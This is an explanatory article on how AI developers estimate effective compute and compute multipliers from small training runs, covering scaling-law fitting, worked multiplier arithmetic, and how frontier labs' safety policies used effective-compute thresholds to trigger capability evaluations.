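# How AI developers measure effective compute from small training runs

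## What effective compute is and how small experiments measure it

Effective compute is the amount of computation that an older, fixed training method would have needed to produce a model as good as a new one. It combines the progress from more computation and from better methods in a single unit. A training run that uses more arithmetic operations generally yields a better model. A company that uses the same number of operations today as it did two years ago will also usually get a better model, because it has since found a better network design, cleaned its data or tuned its settings.

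A developer can rarely observe how much computation the old method would need to match its largest models, because it would have to train a second model that way, using several times as much computation, just for comparison. Developers therefore train many small models, some with the old method and some with the new, and work out from the results how much computation the new method saves.

### Training compute and the recipe

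A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), mostly multiplications and additions, that go into adjusting the parameters. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token, and the usual estimate is

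C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived at the six by counting. To make a prediction, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

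Even this simple count depends on which parameters are included. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI left out the embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) sets out this difference. The choice hardly matters for a large model but can matter a great deal for a very small one, so anyone who measures efficiency on small models has to make it first. Kaplan and colleagues describe a two-layer model that turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, and its embedding table holds about sixteen times as many parameters as the rest of the network. In another model they discuss, with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token, the table adds a little over 5 percent.

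A training run's recipe is everything that defines it apart from its size: the architecture (the design of the network), the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters), the data mixture, the schedule and the remaining settings, or hyperparameters. The formula above describes pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and its behaviour is adjusted according to a score. The small-run method developed around pre-training, which has a single smooth measure of quality.

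### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

That measure is the held-out loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The held-out loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average over text that the developer kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for measuring it.

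Older papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among about seven tokens. Loss and perplexity both depend on how the text is split into tokens. Longer tokens are generally harder to predict, so the losses of two models with different vocabularies need a correction before they can be compared.

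When researchers keep one recipe and raise the compute, the held-out loss tends to fall along a regular curve, the scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable because several words would often have done equally well, and no amount of compute removes that part of the loss. The second term is the gap between the model's loss and E. A sets the size of the gap at one unit of compute, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues interpret the gap as the information about the data that the model has yet to learn. They could fit E for images and video, but had no meaningful estimate of it for natural language, even with the largest language models of the day. The Chinchilla paper did fit a value of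 E for text, though researchers can only infer E from the bend of a curve.

The exponent α is small for language: Kaplan and colleagues, fitting a curve without a floor, put it at about 0.05. At that value, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11 percent. A new recipe that lowers the loss by 3.4 percent with the same compute is therefore equivalent to doubling the compute. This is one reason to express improvements in compute, since small changes in loss can be valuable but are hard to grasp. It also means that a small error in measuring the loss becomes a much larger error in the compute estimate. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that slopes differ between experimental regimes, and treats the scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

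Plotting loss against compute alone also assumes that the compute budget is split sensibly between parameters and data. The split that gives the lowest loss for a given budget is called compute-optimal, and the Chinchilla work put it at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This overtraining is a less efficient use of training compute, but it produces a smaller model that costs less to run.

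### The compute multiplier

Suppose a new recipe reaches with 1 unit of compute the loss that the old recipe reaches with 2. Its compute multiplier is then 2. If the developer now trains a model with the new recipe on 3 units, that run counts as 6 units of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

Developers use the old recipe's scaling law to estimate how much compute that recipe would need to reach the new model's loss, then divide that amount by the compute used to train the new model. Papers also use the terms "compute-equivalent gain", "compute factor" and "efficiency gain" for this ratio.

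A developer can gain a multiplier without a new architecture. The Chinchilla paper mainly advised training smaller models on more text than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that this change alone cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the frontier models of the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x and occasionally of about 10x. Four gains of 1.2x would slightly more than double a company's effective compute if their effects multiplied, but they may not, because two changes can fix the same weakness.

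Amodei's usage is broader than the definition above. He gives his example in dollars (with a 2x multiplier, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million), and he counts better use of hardware as something that shifts the curve. Under the strict definition, a faster chip doesn't increase the multiplier, because it makes each operation cheaper without changing the number of operations. It does let a developer afford more training compute.

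A figure for effective compute is meaningful only if it comes with a baseline, a yardstick and a scale. The baseline is the training recipe whose efficiency is set to 1. The run in the example is worth 6 units against the old recipe, 3 against its own, and could be worth 30 against an even older one. Two companies that each report a tenfold rise in effective compute may have used quite different baselines.

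The multiplier depends on the yardstick, which is the test on which the two recipes have to match. More program code in the training data might give a large multiplier for loss on code and a multiplier below 1 for loss on novels. If the yardstick is a benchmark, the multiplier also depends on the score the recipes have to reach. According to *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, an easy threshold makes better methods look less significant, because early models could soon reach it with a little more compute.

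Scale is the hardest of these to settle with small experiments. *Compute Multipliers* (2023), a practitioner's blog post, defines a multiplier as a discovery that improves efficiency at all model sizes, but the effect of a change can vary with model size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports experiments with nanoGPT, a compact open-source program for training language models. Some changes gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x across the sizes tested. Others, which the paper classes as compute-dependent, made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. A developer that tested those changes only at the smallest size would have rejected them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also lists whether efficiency gains persist from one scale to another as an open question.

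### OpenAI's 2020 study of efficiency

The idea took its present form in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper measured how much compute it took, year by year, to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The target was 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, which means the correct label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch, mostly using open-source versions, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, 44 times less. The required compute had halved about every 16 months.

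OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post that accompanied the paper, compares the adjustment to inflation. A unit of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, so comparing raw figures is misleading, as it is with dollars from different years. Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute much as it is defined now. They asked how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 to the abilities of 2018, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The physical compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied that by a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years and estimated that effective compute had risen 7.5-million-fold.

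They rightly called that estimate speculative. The factor of 25 came from modest image classifiers trained to a fixed accuracy that was easy to reach by then, and they applied it to the largest training runs of 2018, which included game-playing systems. On English-to-French translation, they found a gain of 61x in only three years. The figure of 44 was also sensitive to details of the baseline. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the measured gain would have been 30x if its developers had stopped there. Smoothing the schedule for lowering the learning rate often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with little effect on final performance. The finding that efficiency rose a great deal still holds, but these results suggest treating any single multiplier as accurate to within a factor of perhaps two, unless the people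 reporting it have shown that the baseline was as well tuned as the new recipe.

Hernandez and Brown could retrain their models to the target because, by 2020, reaching AlexNet-level accuracy took little compute. At the frontier, testing what the old recipe would have done with far more compute requires a very large training run. Hernandez and Brown noted that the result could instead be estimated by extrapolating a scaling law. Developers now do this with a scaling ladder, a series of runs with one recipe at increasing compute budgets. The ladder for the reference recipe gives the baseline scaling curve, and a ladder for the new recipe shows how far its results lie from that curve. Meta described such a procedure when it released Muse Spark in April 2026. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the training FLOP needed to reach a set level of performance. It reported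 that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick.

### Why developers keep the count

Developers most commonly use effective compute to choose between training recipes. Almost any idea can score better with more compute, so a fair test holds compute fixed. *Compute Multipliers* applies this rule to new architectures, datasets, optimizers and hyperparameters, and estimates that a 5 percent gain is worth about $5 million of hardware to a company with 4,000 graphics processors at $25,000 each. According to the post, Amodei has ranked such discoveries in interviews among Anthropic's most valuable secrets. Their value gives developers a reason to measure multipliers carefully and to keep them unpublished.

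Developers also use small runs to forecast what a large run will yield and how best to divide its budget, because a large run is too expensive to repeat. The Chinchilla researchers used smaller runs to estimate the best model size for the compute spent on Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. One of their fits gave 40 billion, and they went on to train a model with 70 billion. The extrapolation correctly showed that Gopher was much too large but left the exact size less certain. People outside the companies also forecast in terms of effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an openly speculative post, puts the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 at perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute.

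A better training recipe can produce a much more capable model with the same physical compute, so a company that tracked only physical compute would miss the improvement. For this reason, some developers have used growth in effective compute to decide when to test a model again for dangerous capabilities.

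## What developers have disclosed about their own accounting

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said they would re-examine their models for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. These rules are the best public evidence that developers track effective compute at all, since a company needs a running measure of it to follow them. The published rules contain much less about how each company measures it, and they give no value for any particular model.

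The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has published a convention for counting physical compute. Its *Issue Brief* recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and leaving out discarded versions of the model and operations repeated only to save memory. It allows approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. Two companies that followed these rules would report nearly the same figure for the same run. The brief has no equivalent rules for effective compute, so each developer chooses its own baseline and metric.

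### The first testing rules

Anthropic (2023) included a testing trigger based on effective compute in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy defines AI Safety Levels, each with stricter precautions than the one below. Anthropic committed to testing for the dangerous capabilities of the next level after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests were intended to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the level of real concern. If a model fell just short of the warning level in one round, its effective compute could therefore increase fourfold before the next round without the model becoming dangerous.

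The policy defines a model's effective compute as approximately the compute its training would have required without any advances in pre-training or fine-tuning methods. Anthropic would track how capabilities scale, for example by measuring cross-entropy loss on a test set. It did not identify the test set, the baseline recipe or the fitted curve. The definition also covers fine-tuning, which often makes a model more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The three-month rule suggests that Anthropic didn't expect the loss to capture those gains.

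In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The document does not define effective compute. The separate mention of algorithmic breakthroughs is slightly odd, because effective compute, as Hernandez and Brown used the term at OpenAI three years earlier, already includes better algorithms. OpenAI may have added the breakthrough clause as a precaution, or it may have used the term loosely.

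Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI assigns its highest risk level, Critical, to AI that can do research fully autonomously. As an example, it says such a system might "autonomously identify and validate a 2x compute efficiency improvement". This suggests that OpenAI's researchers had an accepted way to validate a 2x gain, but the framework does not describe it.

In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), Google DeepMind said it was "aiming" to evaluate its models every 6x in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned warning tests that a model would pass before it came within 6x of a critical capability level. A footnote describes effective compute as a performance measure based on scaling laws, meant to "integrate model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress, and compute into a single metric".

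In the same footnote, Google DeepMind roughly estimates that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger, though it warns that there is no direct relationship. The other two companies' policies give no such conversion. The range is consistent with DeepMind's own Chinchilla work. If parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion, six times the compute allows √6, or about 2.4, times as many parameters. The conversion therefore seems to describe scaling up with the same training method. A better algorithm could produce the same 6x increase without a larger model.

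### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 4x trigger

Anthropic publicly applied one of these triggers in June 2024, when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It said that the model improved on Claude 3 Opus, its previous leading model, but did not reach the 4x threshold for its full evaluation protocol. It did not say how far below 4x the model was. On an internal coding evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of the problems, compared with 38 percent for Opus. Each problem required the model to understand an open-source codebase and then fix a bug or add a feature from a plain-language description.

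Critics objected that the trigger was too coarse. The success rate had risen by a factor of 1.7 on a realistic test of autonomous programming, a skill close to those the policy was meant to monitor, and the rule still did not require a full evaluation. They suggested lowering the threshold. Another suggestion was that Anthropic publish forecasts of each model's scores on dangerous-capability tests and reconsider the trigger if a result was 10 percent or more above the forecast. Under version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic already made internal forecasts before each training run, but it described them as information for executives and the board, not as hard commitments. The public therefore could not tell whether the company had expected the 64 percent result.

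Both of Anthropic's statements could be true. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for language, four times the compute lowers the loss by only about 7 percent. But a programming task can involve many steps, and a single mistake may ruin it. If a task had 20 independent steps, a model that got each step right 95.3 percent of the time would finish 38 percent of tasks, and one that got each step right 97.8 percent of the time would finish 64 percent. Better post-training may also have raised the coding score without much effect on the pre-training loss. These explanations support the arithmetic more than the choice of trigger, since the rule was meant to detect when models became able to do more.

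The critics also argued that a 4x trigger can miss performance gains when a model is overtrained. A compute-optimal model with N parameters and 20N training tokens uses 120N² FLOP by the usual formula. A second model with a third of the parameters and nine times the tokens would perform about as well as the first, but would use 360N² FLOP. A third, compute-optimal again, with 3N parameters and 60N tokens, would use 1,080N². Each step multiplies the compute by 3 and so stays below the trigger, but the third model uses nine times the compute of the first, and all of the improvement in performance comes between the second and third models.

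The reply was that this example counts physical compute. If effective compute measures performance against a baseline scaling curve, the first two models have the same effective compute, and the step to the third is a 9x increase, which sets off the trigger. But developers can also find a multiplier from compute-optimal runs and apply it to the physical compute of an overtrained model. The second model then has three times the effective compute of the first. Both methods are reasonable, and Anthropic had not said which it used. The choice mattered for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because critics suspected from its lower price that Anthropic had overtrained it more than Opus.

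From October 2024 the policy compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. This narrows the loophole in the example, because two threefold increases without a comprehensive assessment between them would count as a ninefold increase. Anthropic also assessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capabilities, and its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) refers readers to overviews of that assessment and the one for Claude 3 Opus.

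### Anthropic's revised definition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, has the fullest definition of effective compute in the three companies' early policies. It defines an increase of K as an improvement in a pre-trained model's performance on relevant tasks "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". Anthropic planned to track this during pre-training on a weighted combination of datasets, such as coding and science, related to the dangers it was watching for. Version 2.0 kept the 4x trigger but applied it to automated tests in risk-relevant areas. A model that improved mainly at code could reach the trigger sooner than under a general measure of loss, which partly addressed the complaint about Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

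An outsider still could not reproduce the calculation, because the policy does not name the datasets, their weights or the baseline model. It also does not specify whether the baseline changes after each comprehensive assessment. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another metric.

Anthropic left post-training out of its effective compute figure. A model was also due for a comprehensive assessment once it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods (ways of getting a model to show what it can do, such as better prompts or tools). Anthropic counted these gains in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for them. The interval had previously been three months, which the company said had forced its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. *Anthropic rewrote its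 RSP*, a critical post on the new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. The post preferred a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that they did not understand this complaint.

Anthropic removed the 6x safety buffer in the same revision. It admitted that in one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. A company can compare a new model with an old one by running both on the same test. Establishing a buffer is much harder, because the company also has to know how much more compute would produce a capability that no model yet has.

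In its 2024 policy, Anthropic said that it would not train a model with capabilities comparable to or greater than those of a model that required its ASL-3 Security Standard, the next level of protection against theft, until it had that standard in place. It defined "comparable or greater" as 1x or more in effective compute. Near 1x, a 20 percent error in the estimate could determine whether training has to pause, though an error of that size rarely matters when the threshold is 4x.

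### The threshold for accelerated AI research

The 2024 policy also used effective compute to define when AI would be speeding up AI research to a worrying degree. Anthropic estimated that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years of such growth to happen in one, which the policy gives as roughly 1,000x (35 squared is 1,225).

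The 35x is the product of three yearly factors: 4.2x for growth in physical training compute, 2.8x for more efficient algorithms and 3x for post-training. Anthropic took the first two from Epoch AI's published work and labelled the third an informal estimate. The policy's figure for industry-wide growth in effective compute therefore doesn't draw on Anthropic's own small training runs. Without the informal estimate, growth would fall to about 11.8x a year and the threshold to about 140x. Anthropic allowed 3x a year for post-training although it said in the same policy that it had no metric for post-training gains.

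These estimates also suggest roughly how often the three companies' triggers would have been reached. If pre-training compute and algorithms together improved 11.8-fold a year, a developer keeping pace would pass a 2x trigger about every three and a half months, a 4x trigger about every seven months and a 6x trigger about every nine months. Anthropic's six-month rule for post-training would then usually have applied before its 4x rule.

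Anthropic has since changed the wording of the threshold. Version 2.1 (March 2025) separated the ability to fully automate entry-level research work from the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Version 3.0 (February 2026) was a comprehensive rewrite, and its acceleration threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers were unsure what had to double, and in version 3.1 (April 2026) Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Its summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3, the latter from May 2026, list no further change to this threshold.

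In the 2024 figures, algorithms and post-training together contributed 8.4x a year. If AI doubled researchers' productivity and their methods then improved twice as fast, that factor would rise to about 70x. With physical compute still growing 4.2x a year, the total would be about 300x, well short of the 1,000x in the older version. Under the current reading, a company's researchers could therefore become twice as productive and the company would still be below the threshold. Applying the new wording also requires a measure of aggregate capabilities, and Anthropic's summary of the change does not name one.

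### What remains of the triggers

Google DeepMind has moved furthest from a fixed interval between assessments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, ties a critical capability assessment to the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance could undermine the case for accepting their risks. To judge this, the company considers a model's provenance, size, modality and results on general benchmarks. Its account of when to assess a model no longer mentions effective compute. The framework keeps a safety buffer but no longer gives a number for it, and Google DeepMind says it may test more often if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

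Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes measuring dangerous capabilities "during each covered deployment". OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so it releases better models more often and needs evaluations that can keep up. This weakens the case for any trigger based mainly on pre-training.

Version 2 also has a new test for runaway self-improvement. The 2023 framework listed autonomously finding a 2x efficiency gain as an example of the Critical level. Now a model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3. Elapsed time is easier to check than a scaling curve, but someone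 still has to judge whether two steps between models are equal in size.

Anthropic's position is less clear from its public summaries. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still had a section on the preliminary assessment, which in 2024 contained the 4x trigger. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3 describe new safety roadmaps and risk reports but don't indicate whether the 4x interval remains.

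The early triggers were never an industry standard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI systems, counts twelve companies with published policies of this kind. The three that chose effective compute set different intervals.

### Published multipliers

Figures for actual efficiency gains have mostly come from product announcements and essays. The broadest account is Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, in which he estimated the combined pace of the multipliers he described. Work at OpenAI in 2020 had implied about 1.68x a year, and he guessed that the rate had since risen to perhaps 4x. He was arguing that DeepSeek's cheap and capable V3 model roughly fit the existing trend in costs.

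Amodei's 4x includes more efficient use of hardware as well as better algorithms, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.8x in Anthropic's policy of three months earlier, which covers algorithms alone. The essay does not name a baseline recipe, a test or any of the discoveries behind the multipliers. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leadership thinks about research in terms of multipliers, but weaker evidence for any particular rate.

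OpenAI's best-known claim of this kind concerns GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Press reports quoted the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, as saying that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". The same sentence said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. OpenAI reportedly removed that statement soon afterwards, so the efficiency figure is best treated as an early claim that the company may no longer stand behind. "Computational efficiency" could also refer to either training the model or running it. If it meant training, a tenfold gain between the two release dates is a little over 3x a year, which falls between the policy's 2.8x and Amodei's 4x. However, the three figures measure different things, so their agreement is weak evidence.

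Meta's claim for Muse Spark is more specific, because Meta names the comparison model and outlines the method. The reported saving still depends on the performance level at which Meta compared the two recipes. Microsoft AI has also published a method for calculating efficiency gains, and OpenAI has published a series of held-out losses.

DeepSeek and xAI are better known for statements about physical compute. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The usual formula then gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, it advertised ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Neither figure is a compute multiplier. Converting DeepSeek's figure to effective compute would require estimating how much compute a named older recipe needs to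 match V3.

| Developer | Stated yardstick | Stated baseline | Published number | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | Weighted datasets, such as coding and science | An unnamed "baseline model" | 4x trigger; about 35x a year for the whole industry | Datasets, weights, baseline curve, value for any model |
| Anthropic, Amodei's essay | None; gives an example in dollars | None | Multipliers of about 1.2x, 2x and 10x; perhaps 4x a year overall | The discoveries, test results, separate figure for hardware |
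| OpenAI, 2023 framework | None | None | 2x trigger | A definition of effective compute |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | "Computational efficiency" | GPT-4 | More than 10x, apparently withdrawn | Whether it concerns training; the method |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 framework | Model performance, through scaling laws | None | 6x trigger, roughly 2 to 2.5 times the model size | Test data, fitted curve, value for any model |
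| Meta, Muse Spark | Training FLOP to reach a set level of performance | Llama 4 Maverick | More than 10x | Individual runs, margin of error |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Physical compute only | None | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from its figures | A multiplier against an older recipe |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Physical compute only | Unnamed earlier models | 10x the compute | A FLOP count, any measure of efficiency |

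## Fitting a baseline curve and reading off the compute multiplier

To turn a lower loss into a compute multiplier, a developer goes through seven steps:

1. Choose a held-out set and use it for every run.
2. Train the baseline recipe at several compute budgets.
3. Tune the hyperparameters at each budget and find a good split between parameters and training tokens.
4. Fit a curve, L(C), to the baseline's losses.
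5. Train the new recipe and measure its loss.
6. Use the baseline curve to find how much compute the old recipe would need to reach that loss.
7. Divide that amount by the compute the new recipe used.

Researchers have documented all of these steps in open papers, but most frontier developers have not published the exact versions they use. In *ArchSpace*, a proposal for a public platform for testing network designs, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) complain that companies rarely report which ideas worked, which they abandoned and why. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, is one of the fullest accounts from a developer. It gives the formula, the sizes of the models in the ladder and a few worked comparisons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably do something similar, but that is an inference from open research and the short descriptions in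 their policies.

### Building the baseline ladder

Every run has to use the same held-out text and, ideally, the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues average the loss over eleven kinds of text. Microsoft AI combines nearly 40 private test sets and gives code half the total weight.

In Microsoft AI's ladder, the number of layers determines almost everything else about a model. The smallest model has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters (those it uses for any one token), and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. Width grows in proportion to depth, so the models all have nearly the same shape. Otherwise, the fitted curve would mix the effect of shape with the effect of compute. Microsoft AI sometimes tests an idea on only part of the ladder. In one comparison of network layouts, it used only the models with 12 to 30 layers, the largest of which has 2.6 billion active parameters.

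The developer also has to divide each compute budget between parameters and data. Microsoft AI keeps the number of training tokens per active parameter constant along a ladder. Most of its architecture tests use 100 to 200, which it considers near compute-optimal, while it typically overtrains its main models at 500 to 1,000. Wang and colleagues search for the best split instead. They train four to six models of different sizes at each of five budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Larger models get fewer tokens, so all the runs at one budget use the same amount of compute. If the baseline had a poor split, its loss would be higher than necessary and the comparison would overstate the new recipe's improvement.

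A thorough search takes many training runs. Wang and colleagues describe three levels of effort. The simplest reuses the baseline's best settings and takes one run per compute budget, or five in all. A search over model sizes takes 20 to 30 runs. The most thorough also tunes the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates). With a four-by-four grid of these settings for every model, it would take 320 to 480 runs. The simplest level is reasonable when the new design resembles the baseline, because the best settings are then likely to be similar.

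Many researchers tune the small models and predict good settings for the large ones. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested a change in how a model represents the distance between words. For each recipe, they tried learning rates about 1.4x apart until one did better than those on either side. They did this for their three smallest models and extrapolated the result to the two largest, with 1.34 and 2.5 billion parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) describes a check on such predictions, in which the researchers halved and doubled the predicted learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). None of these changes lowered the loss by more than 0.1 percent, which they treated as noise.

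Small runs can also repeat data less than large ones, which may go through their best sources several times. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, gave smaller models smaller pools of data, so that every model saw the web text once and the code and mathematics four times. Microsoft AI also shrinks its data sources in small runs to imitate the repetition in the final run. If small runs used only fresh data, a developer could choose settings that work well in them but let a large model overfit.

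### Fitting the curve

The usual curve is the scaling law with a floor, L(C) = E + A·C^(−α). A program fits E, A and α to the measured losses. Wang and colleagues minimise the differences in log loss and give large differences less weight than ordinary least squares would, so one bad run can't distort the whole curve.

Fitting three unknowns requires at least three compute budgets, and with exactly three the curve passes through every point, so the fit gives no estimate of its error. Karypis and colleagues had five models, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and found E = 0.641, A = 26.4 and α = 0.0574. However, every value of E from 0.3 to 1.0 fitted their data with a typical error below 0.006. As E rose across that range, the best α rose from 0.050 to 0.069. Over the range of compute they tested, a curve that falls quickly toward a high floor looks nearly the same as one that falls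 slowly toward a low floor.

More runs within the same range of compute may not solve this. Karypis and colleagues fitted three recipes together with one shared E, since the unpredictability of the text should not depend on the recipe. The three curves were nearly parallel, so the additional data hardly narrowed the possible values of E. A wider range of compute would have helped more.

The accuracy of the fit also depends on the form of the equation. Wang and colleagues fitted two equations to the lowest loss at each size and budget. The Chinchilla form, which adds separate terms for model size and data, had an average error of 0.48 percent for one baseline design and 0.62 percent for another. A version in which the two terms interact had average errors of 0.13 and 0.11 percent. The Chinchilla form was least accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, which is a problem for extending the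 curve to larger budgets. At a loss of 2.5, an error of half a percent is 0.0125, larger than any of the improvements that Karypis and colleagues were trying to measure.

A good way to test a fitted curve is to leave out the largest model and predict its loss. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted a scaling law to models of 60 to 271 million parameters and predicted the losses of 778-million-parameter models to within 0.3 percent. They predicted the gap between the old and new designs more accurately, to within 0.05 percent, because the law was off by about the same amount for both. This is encouraging for compute multipliers, which depend on that gap.

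### From a loss gap to a multiplier

Suppose a developer trains both recipes with the same compute, C. Let R be the reducible part of the loss, L − E. The baseline's value is

R_base = A·C^(−α)

To match the new recipe, the baseline would need some larger amount of compute, C*, at which

R_new = A·C*^(−α)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes A:

R_base / R_new = (C* / C)^α

The compute multiplier m is C*/C, so

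m = (R_base / R_new)^(1/α)

If α = 0.05, R_base = 0.800 and R_new = 0.772, then R_base/R_new is 1.0363. Raising this ratio to the power 1/0.05, or 20, gives 2.04, so the baseline would need about twice the compute to match the new recipe. If E is 1.600, the measured losses are 2.400 and 2.372, which differ by only 1.2 percent.

For small gaps there is a simpler form. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln m = ln(R_base / R_new) / α, and when the two values of R are close this is approximately

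ln m ≈ ΔL / (αR)

where ΔL is the difference in loss. In the example, 0.028 divided by 0.05 × 0.800 is 0.70, and e^0.70 is 2.01. The quantity αR is the slope of the baseline curve, meaning how much the loss falls for each unit of ln C. In this example, doubling the baseline's compute lowers its loss by about 0.027, so an improvement of 0.028 is worth slightly more than one doubling. The developer mainly needs to know how steep the baseline curve is near the new result. Several fits with different values of E can agree closely on that.

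The slope also determines how much an error in the loss changes the multiplier. If the new recipe's loss is wrong by 0.004, which is less than 0.2 percent of the total loss, ln m changes by 0.004/0.04, or 0.1, and the multiplier changes by about 10 percent. The exact formula gives a multiplier of 1.84 if the loss is 0.004 higher and 2.26 if it is 0.004 lower.

The illustrative curve is flatter than the curves researchers find for small models. With the values Karypis and colleagues fitted, the slope αR is about 0.096 for their largest model, so an error of 0.004 in the loss would move the multiplier by only about 4 percent. That is still more than the gain they report at that size. As models grow, R falls and the slope shrinks, so the same error in the loss moves the multiplier more.

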